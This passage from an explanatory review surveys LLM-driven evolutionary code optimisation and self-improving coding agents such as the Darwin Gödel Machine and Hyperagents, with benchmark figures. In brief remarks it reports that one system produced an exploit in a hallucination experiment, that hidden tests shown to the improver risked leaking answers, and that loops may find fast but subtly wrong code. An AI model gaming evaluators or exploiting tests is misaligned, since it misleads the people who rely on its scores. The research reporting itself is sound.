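The first is renting cheap computers. Cloud companies sell spare capacity as "spot instances", which cost 60 to 90 percent less than ordinary machines but can be taken back at any moment. Anyone running a job with a deadline has to balance the low price against the time lost in restarts. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job with a steady schedule and takes any available spot instance when the job is behind, so it can waste time on a series of instances that the provider takes back almost immediately. The evolved policy tracks how stable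 spot instances have been recently, and waits if they look unreliable and the deadline is far enough away.

Another problem is balancing load in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Some experts are much busier than others, so the operator copies the busy ones and spreads the work evenly over many GPUs. An open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, and a private program from an unnamed leading lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. It sorts the experts by load and deals them out to the GPUs in a zigzag, reversing direction after each round so that the same GPU doesn't always get the heaviest expert. The private program already used this pattern, but it was probably not in the training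 data of the language model OpenEvolve used.

The loop also improved a program for database queries that call a language model once for each row of a table. The model can reuse earlier work when two prompts begin with the same text, so the program reorders rows and columns to make the prompts' openings match. The evolved version allows about as much reuse as the published algorithm but finds the new order about three times faster, mainly by avoiding repeated counting and slow table lookups.

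Transaction scheduling gave a mixed result. A database can finish a set of transactions sooner if it avoids running those that need the same data at the same time. In the online setting, where the scheduler cannot revise earlier choices, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm, Shortest Makespan First, probably because the model had seen the paper in training. In the offline setting, where the scheduler can rearrange a whole batch, the loop found a schedule that finished 34 percent sooner than Shortest Makespan First's. But Shortest Makespan First was built for the online setting and runs in linear time, while the evolved algorithm takes quadratic time. The evaluator for this problem also had a flaw, so its results should be read with extra caution.

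| Problem | Human baseline | Gain | Time and model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Published policy | Savings 7% higher on average, up to 16.7% | 5 hours, under $20 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Researchers' extension of that policy | Cost 26% lower | 1 hour, up to $5 |
| Expert placement | Private program from a leading lab | About 5 times faster | 5 hours, under $10 |
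| Model queries over tables | Published algorithm | About 3 times faster | 1 hour, under $7 |
| Offline transaction scheduling | Published online algorithm | 34% shorter schedule | Under 2 hours, under $20 |

The size of some of these gains is uncertain. A summary table in *Barbarians at the Gate* gives speedups of 2 times for expert placement and 3.9 times for the table queries, and a 20 percent improvement for transactions. The costs also exclude the time people spent writing the prompts and evaluators, which was usually a few hours to a few days.

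The same group later compared three frameworks more systematically in *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), using ten problems, with 100 iterations per run and three repeats. Their best results were larger than before, with a 13-fold speedup for expert placement and a 60 percent improvement for offline transactions. The averages were less impressive. On the single-region spot problem, the published human policy had a cost score of 101.7, where lower is better. With GPT-5 as the model, OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 and ShinkaEvolve 107.2, both worse than the human policy. Only GEPA, in which the model reflects in words on earlier attempts, did better, at 99.1. On a problem about moving data between clouds, the researchers report no improvement over the human algorithm.

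Most of these experiments used simulators, which can replay recorded workloads far faster than a real system could. The low cost of the runs depends on this speed. But a better score in a simulator doesn't establish a saving in a working data centre, so the Berkeley results are weaker evidence about software in use than Google's scheduling rule.

Cheng and colleagues expect loops to work best when three conditions hold:

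- **The change is local.** A scheduler or cache manager is a small piece of code that a model can rewrite without touching the rest. A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement is much harder because its parts interact.
- **The result is easy to check.** A load balancer is correct if every request reaches a server that can handle it. Checking that an arbitrary rewrite of a database query always gives the same answer is impossible in general.
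- **Each test is quick and cheap.** Tests that take hours on many GPUs soon become unaffordable.

One of their weaker cases was compressing a model's weights. A run took 12 hours, and the compressed model predicted text 14.2 percent worse than the baseline at a similar size. They also see little reason to use a loop if a standard solver can already handle the problem.

### Finding the slow code

In a large program, somebody first has to find the code worth improving. Engineers usually do this with a profiler, which records how long each part of a running program takes and how often the program calls it. Salesforce, a business software company, built this step into its *CodeEvolve* (2026), which extends OpenEvolve. It is a different system from the open-source *CodeEvolve* of 2025.

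Salesforce's system combines the profiler's measurements with a map of which functions call which others. It selects any function whose total running time or number of calls exceeds a set limit. The loop may edit only that function. The only other code in the prompt is the functions directly connected to it, which show the model how the function has to work with the rest of the program.

Every proposal must compile and pass the existing unit tests, which check whether a piece of code returns the right output for given inputs. If a proposal fails, another agent reads the error messages and tries to repair it. Proposals that pass go on to performance tests, automatic code checks and a review by a language model. In an experiment on Apex, Salesforce's own programming language, plain OpenEvolve produced about 8 valid programs in 20 iterations, and the full system produced 19.5. The best score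 rose only from 0.942 to 0.950, so the benefit was mostly a more reliable search.

The main test used seven frequently called functions from Salesforce's large Java codebase. The researchers replayed real production traffic in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and compared the loop with a single request to a model:

| Function | Single request | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a collection | 42.31× | 90.34× |
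| Generating variants of an ID | 1.58× | 8.44× |
| Hashing a domain name | 1.32× | 2.06× |
| Constructing a name object | 0.85× | 1.85× |
| Comparing two names | 1.16× | 1.39× |
| Hashing a field identifier | 1.38× | 1.27× |
| Writing out a record | 1.26× | 1.21× |
| **Average** | **7.12×** | **15.22×** |

The average of 15.22 comes mostly from the first function. Without it, the loop's average falls to 2.7, and the median of all seven is 1.85. The original function searched one whole list for every item in another, which could take a million comparisons with 1,000 items in each. The loop put one list into a hash set, which can look up an item almost immediately, and reduced the work to roughly 2,000 steps. Programmers learn this fix early and it is not a new algorithm, but the result shows that the loop can find and test ordinary improvements in a large codebase.

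The loop beat the single request on five functions, but it also used different models and made many more model calls, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The single requests went to Claude 4 Sonnet, while the loop's figures are averages over GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Mistral and an internal model. The loop's advantage is easier to explain for the construction of name objects, where the single request made the code slower on average. A loop that measures every proposal can reject such a change.

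Profiling also helps agents that improve a whole repository without an evolutionary archive. *PerfAgent* (2026) gives an ordinary coding agent measurements from a profiler and makes it continue after its first successful edit. With GPT-5.1, the share of edits that matched an expert's speedup rose from 19.6 to 39.2 percent on GSO, a benchmark of performance problems in real codebases, and from 26 to 74 percent on SWE-fficiency-Lite, another such benchmark. Part of the benefit of a code improvement loop may therefore come from accurate measurements and repeated attempts, which do not require a population of programs.

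### From one function to the whole program

A function can become 90 times faster while the program around it hardly changes. The relation between the two is known as Amdahl's law, which *EffiPair* (2026) uses to explain why optimisation should begin with the code that takes the most time. If a function takes a fraction p of the program's running time and becomes k times faster, the speedup of the whole program is

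S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and spends 20 of them in one function. If that function becomes 15 times faster, it takes about 1.3 seconds. The rest of the program still takes 80 seconds, so the total falls to 81.3 seconds and the program runs about 1.23 times faster. Even if the function took no time, the program would run only 1.25 times faster.

Salesforce's *CodeEvolve* reports no speedup for the whole application. Its average speedup doesn't measure this, because it weights every function equally, regardless of how long each takes to run. If the seven functions had originally taken equal time, the reported speedups would make them only about twice as fast as a group. The application also contains much other code, so its overall gain would be smaller.

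Google's training kernel is a real example of the same effect. Making the kernel 23 percent faster cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which implies that it originally accounted for only about 5 percent of that time. The saving can still be worth a lot of money because training a large model uses so much computing power.

### Encryption on Google's chips

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is several orders of magnitude slower than working on unencrypted data. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Google researchers Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to speed it up by using AlphaEvolve to tune the code for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

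The researchers first evolved only polynomial multiplication, one of the basic operations. This did not speed up the full calculation, partly because moving data between operations also takes time. They then let the loop change several connected operations and scored each proposal by the running time of the larger procedure on a real chip. They also added the profiler's records to the prompt to show the model where the delays were.

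After 24 hours with 100 TPUs, the loop had cut the time for bootstrapping, a central procedure in one encryption scheme, from 10 to 4 milliseconds. In another scheme, it made a rotation of encrypted data 1.31 times faster and a multiplication 1.18 times faster. Experts had already optimised the baseline libraries for these chips.

Most of the improvements were detailed changes to the implementation, as the prompts requested. The loop changed the code to process several steps of a calculation together so that they could reuse the same values, and to split a large block of data so that the chip could load one part while working on another. The largest gain came from removing a conversion between number formats, which was unnecessary because the existing format could already represent every value from 0 to 255 that the calculation needed.

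A small mistake in encryption code can make the output useless or the system insecure. The evaluator therefore encrypted random inputs, ran the proposed code, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. It also required the encryption settings to meet a standard level of security. An early version did not test every entry in a small lookup table, so Gorantala and colleagues had to extend it to cover them all. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the new code behaves like the old code on every input, so a programmer reviews the best proposal before adding it to the library.

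### Rules inside a compiler

A safer way to use a loop is to apply it to a compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite some of the decision rules in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework. One rule determines whether to "inline" a function, that is, replace a call to it with a copy of its code. Inlining saves the time spent making the call and can reveal further simplifications, but too many copies make the program larger.

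LLVM already checks whether inlining a particular call is allowed before it uses the rule to decide whether to do so. A bad rule can therefore make the compiled program slow or large, but not incorrect. This protection is stronger than unit tests, which cover only the cases that somebody wrote down.

The loop began with a rule that never inlined anything and, after a day and a half, produced one that made Google's test program 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's has to serve more purposes. The new rule takes into account, for example, that a function with only one caller is usually worth inlining because the compiler can then delete the original.

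Improving speed was harder because running time, unlike program size, varies from test to test and takes longer to measure. Starting from the same empty rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules levelled off at 2.4 percent slower than LLVM. Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM after about a week. The researchers then started Gemini 3 Pro from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, and it produced one that was 0.61 percent faster than LLVM. This is a real gain over code that experts have tuned for decades, but it took two models and a change of plan by the researchers.

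Chen and colleagues also tested whether the reductions in size would last. They applied the rule to four versions of the program from consecutive months, and it saved between 5.75 and 5.95 percent each time. On more than ten other production programs, it saved 8.79 percent on average. Google was already using a neural network for these decisions, and the network saved 8.52 percent. The evolved rule is easier to read and maintain than the network, but it shrinks programs only slightly more. In their 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve helped reduce the storage needed for software by nearly 9 percent. That figure probably refers to Magellan. If so, most of the saving was already available from the neural network.

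### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google now sells this approach to other companies. AlphaEvolve entered private preview in December 2025 and became available to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The customer provides the starting program and the evaluator, Google's service sends proposals, and the customer tests them on its own computers and returns the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

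The announcement includes results from early customers. The software company JetBrains improved the performance of its programming tools by 15 to 20 percent. FM Logistic found warehouse routes that were 10.4 percent better than its already optimised ones, saving staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut running time by more than 90 percent, though only on benchmark datasets.

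These examples show that companies outside Google find the method useful, but they come from a sales announcement. Google chose which customers to feature, and the short accounts rarely give enough detail to check the baseline. The accounts also omit how many customers tried AlphaEvolve and gained nothing.

Customers still do much of the work. InfoQ (2026) points out that the evaluator has to measure every property the customer cares about, because the search may otherwise find code that is fast but subtly wrong. Dmitrii Batkovich, director of engineering at JetBrains, says engineers there still control the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

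## The case that agents can improve by rewriting their own code

A loop that speeds up a compiler or a scheduler usually gets no better at its own work, but one that improves a coding agent might. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent's scaffold is a codebase like any other, so an agent that gets better at editing software should also get better at editing itself. Each gain might then make the next one easier. The team, whose senior authors include Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, hopes for progress that builds on itself, as it does in science and technology.

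This claim is stronger than the claim that a loop can raise an agent's score. An improver whose skill never changes can raise the score for a while by fixing one weakness after another, but gains can compound only if the improver gets better too.

### From proof to evidence

Early self-modifying programs had no reliable way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

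The Gödel machine goes to the other extreme with its demand for proof. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world and collects rewards, while the other searches for proofs. The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher works through possible rewrites together with possible proofs, and it carries out a rewrite only after proving that

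U(make this rewrite now) > U(keep the present program),

where U is the expected utility. The right-hand side already counts every rewrite that the present program might find later. A proof therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

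The machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Coding agents present a more ordinary difficulty, because nobody has axioms from which to derive the effects of a change. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps an agent depends on the language model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. It is much easier to install the tool, give the agent some programming tasks and count how many it solves, although the result may not hold for other tasks.

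### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' system uses a benchmark instead of the proof and keeps an archive of agents. They ran it separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, all of which human reviewers judged solvable. Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages, and most need a solution in only one file.

A run starts with one simple agent. For SWE-bench, this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with two tools: a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite a whole file. One iteration then goes as follows:

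1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, together with the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
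4. The new agent tries 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two so far goes on to another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for picking parents is simple enough to work through. Let α be the share of tasks an agent solves and n the number of its working children. Its chance of selection is proportional to

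w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half of its tasks and about 0.047 if it solves 20 percent, so the system picks the weaker agent roughly a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked. This keeps the search from building only on one early success.

Showing o1 the hidden tests could have leaked answers into the new agents. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this, although the system produced an exploit in a separate experiment on hallucination.

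Over 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench subsets of at most 200 tasks rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the changes were sensible, conventional engineering. The agents gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace a given piece of text, and they began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them and ended that lineage.

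To find out which parts mattered, the researchers ran reduced versions of the system. In one, the starting agent made all the edits. Another had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
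| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |

The archive clearly mattered, since the system made almost no progress without it. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. With a fixed improver, the agents still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the progress did not depend on the improver getting better. The remaining 11 points are the evidence for the group's main idea.

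Even that difference is hard to interpret. The full system cost about $22,000 and the fixed-improver version about $10,000, for the same number of iterations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give no standard deviation for the reduced versions.

They also tested whether the evolved agents were useful in other settings. They changed the language model inside an agent, or moved the agent to the other benchmark:

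| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

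The agent evolved on SWE-bench did well almost everywhere, which is good evidence that its new tools were useful in general. But with either Claude model, the agent evolved on Polyglot solved only about three more of the 225 exercises than the starting agent. It had evolved with o3-mini, and many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

The jump to 59.5 percent also reflects how crude the starting agent was. The researchers had kept its scaffold simple to leave room for improvement. With that scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no more tasks than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scaffold was probably limiting both models.

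An agent in this system could rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the archive's rules, the benchmark, or the step in which o1 decided what to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like future systems to retrain the model as well, but they left this out because of the computing it would take.

Ordinary agents have since overtaken these scores. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 74.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) at 66.0 percent, both before any evolution of the scaffold. Newer models have come out since. Lin and colleagues then had language models write "skills" for the agents, which are instructions that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. The skills raised Opus 4.6's score by at most 2.6 points, but they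 raised Qwen3-235B's by 19.3 points from a starting score of 20.7 percent. Improving the scaffold may therefore help less as models get stronger, at least on a benchmark where they already solve most of the tasks.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a mediocre agent can have better descendants than a high-scoring one. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) examined finished runs and compared the measure used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, another self-improving agent from 2025, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

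Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is

value of an agent = tests passed by its clade / tests taken by its clade.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass 22 of 90. Together they pass 28 of 100, so A's value is 0.28. Agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 56 of 110, so its value is 60/120, or 0.5. The system will usually choose B as the next parent, although A's own score is higher. It adds some randomness so that agents with few tests can also be chosen.

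This estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on the SWE-bench tasks. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its own score could not influence the estimate. On Polyglot, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.27 for SICA.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a system that knew the true long-term value of each agent's clade could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. One assumption is that searching for proofs uses no resources. A real system also has only estimates of the values, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

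The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent a whole batch of tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also saves computing time by running one test at a time, so it can drop an agent that starts badly. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests run so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With a budget of 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

The researchers compared the three systems using the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the starting agent scored 40.0 percent, SICA reached 50.0, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7. The last two differ by only two tasks. The saving in computing is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5 percent in 347 hours, compared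 with 27.1 percent in 2,385 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested this agent on tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that had not been used in the search. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system running on the same model. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks. The lead over SWE-agent was only one task, so the result supports the researchers' claim to have matched human designers, but would not support a claim to have beaten them.

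Later systems kept the tree of agents but changed how it grows. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lines of descent handled the same task and uses the differences to guide the next edit. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on randomly drawn tasks, so an agent can look good because it drew easy ones. In their system, a language model compares the code of two agents at a time, before either has finished its tests, and the system uses the wins and losses to rank the agents. It tests the most promising agents first, all on the same 50 tasks.

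Fu and colleagues started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first Polyglot agent, which also scored 14.2 percent in their tests. Their system reached 35.1 percent in 30 steps for about $150, and three more runs ended between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had needed 80 steps to reach 30.7 percent. Some of the advantage may come from newer models, since Fu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to make the edits and the original used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, the method clearly does not have to be as expensive as it was in the 2025 experiment.

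### Making the improver editable

In all these systems, people still write part of the improvement procedure. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to o1 are specific to coding agents. This is a problem outside programming, because an agent that got better at writing poems would be no better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore puts the improvement procedure inside the program that evolves. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes changes. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left, and it can edit any part of the program, including itself. The archive works much as before. In the main experiments, the hyperagent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents, which stay outside the program.

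This freedom brought no clear advantage on Polyglot, where the score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran the system on two other kinds of task at once. In one, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and their final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores over five runs on held-out tests.

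| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading because the starting agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format, so part of the later gain came from fixing that. The robot task is a fairer comparison, and there too the editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one. Its agents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine's agents often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

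The most demanding comparison is with the hand-adapted version, because the researchers had rewritten its instructions for each kind of task. Hyperagents scored higher than it on both kinds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The system seems to have automated work that a person could have done about as well, which is useful if there are many kinds of task.

The meta agents made some changes that a careful engineer might make, such as writing code to track scores over time and keeping notes for later generations. In one note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 had judged 63 percent of papers correctly but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should be to combine the two. In a later note, a meta agent attributed a drop in accuracy to an overcorrection that had led one agent to accept 94 percent of papers.

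*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) tested a similar design on text-based games. One language model plays the game, rewrites its scaffold, and rewrites the strategy for making those changes, while an outermost layer of code stays fixed. The model's progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, a game about following instructions, and by 33.0 in Crafter, a survival game. Its progress did not improve in NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou concludes that a new scaffold cannot make up for a model that is too weak for the task, and that the loop also needs informative scores.

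### Whether a better coder is a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are better at improving themselves. The success of an agent's descendants is an imperfect test of this assumption. Because a child inherits its parent's code, a high-scoring agent can have high-scoring descendants even if it is poor at editing.

A proper experiment has to separate the two abilities. Researchers could have the starting agent and an evolved one each try to improve the same third program, using the same language model, information and number of attempts. They would score the resulting programs on new tasks and repeat the procedure often enough to average out luck. Because both agents would start with the same program, a consistent difference in the results would have to come from their skill at improving programs.

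Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The meta agent could change the task agent for 50 iterations but could not change itself. By moving the two parts separately, the researchers could see which of them mattered:

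| Part taken from the evolved hyperagent | Median gain in test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is direct evidence that a loop can produce an agent that is better at improving agents, and that this skill can carry over to an unfamiliar kind of task. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 on the same test. They had become better at their original tasks, but not at improving agents for a new one.

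The size of the effect is less certain. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent could make a large immediate gain by fixing that alone. The advantage also shrank in a longer experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing themselves. After 200 iterations, runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, not significantly different from the 0.610 reached by runs that began from scratch. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that gains get harder to make at higher scores, and they state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

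Lin and colleagues separated the two abilities in another way, by varying the language model. They had seven models write improvements and tested these on three agents, each built on a different model. The strongest coders did not write the most useful improvements, and the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on each of the three benchmarks. The most useful additions for SWE-bench came from Qwen3-235B, which solves only 20.7 percent of the tasks itself, compared with 74.2 percent for Opus 4.6.

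This may be because spotting a missing step in a log doesn't take much coding ability, as one of their examples suggests. An agent based on Opus 4.6 kept failing a data-processing task because it left out a filter. Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, each wrote a skill for the task. The two skills described essentially the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either one.

These results count against the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption, but they don't refute it. Lin and colleagues' improvers wrote skills, prompts and notes, which is easier than restructuring an agent's code without breaking it. The best evidence on that harder task is still the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver, but the two versions soon had different agents to work on. Wu, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems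 have become better at producing improvements in limited settings, but that nobody has shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

AI companies have also reported that AI is speeding up their own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Google DeepMind reported more specifically that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, slightly shortened Gemini's training. This evidence concerns whole companies, where people set the research goals and train new models, so it cannot show what an agent achieves by rewriting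 its own code. METR's estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

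## The case that simpler methods do as well

Most of the systems described so far use archives, islands and special rules for choosing parents. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) argue that these features add little. They attribute a loop's results mostly to what people provide before the search begins: the language model, the formulation of the problem, the hints in the prompt and the evaluator. They suggest that researchers overlooked this because they seldom compared new loops with much simpler methods, and because a record-breaking answer makes the search that found it look effective.

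Their most thorough tests are of ShinkaEvolve, a loop from the company Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern, so the criticism does not come from a competitor.

### ShinkaEvolve and two baselines

ShinkaEvolve is designed to find good programs with few proposals. It tends to select parents that score above their island's median and have few children, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Before testing a new program, it compares the code with other programs on the same island using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. If the similarity to any of those programs exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is different enough to be worth testing. ShinkaEvolve also uses several language models to make edits and gradually shifts towards those whose edits improve most on the parent programs. Every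 so often, a model summarises what has worked and adds advice to the prompt.

*ShinkaEvolve* reports that, with these components, its system beat AlphaEvolve's score on the 26-circle packing problem within 150 proposals. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $12.

One of the two baselines compared with ShinkaEvolve is independent sampling. It repeatedly sends the model the same task description, without any earlier programs, then tests every answer and keeps the best.

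Sequential conditioned sampling works in generations of 20 programs. The first generation is the same as independent sampling. For each program in a later generation, the method picks three programs at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully, and adds them and their scores to the prompt. Scores don't affect the selection, so a poor program that runs is as likely to appear in the prompt as the best one. After ten generations, the method starts again from nothing.

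ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, while sequential conditioned sampling has three and independent sampling has none. Each of the two sampling baselines fits in a single Python file.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues chose nine of the problems on which Novikov and colleagues had tested AlphaEvolve. They gave each of the three methods a budget of $20 for model calls per problem and the same short prompts, which contained very little advice. The baselines used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve combined it with two cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings, so the researchers adjusted some of them to improve its performance.

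In the table, the set problem is to find a set of whole numbers with many more differences than sums. The distance problem is to place 16 points in the plane so that the largest and smallest distances between them are as similar as possible. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's scores come from its first paper, and it later improved on some of them.

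| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
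| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
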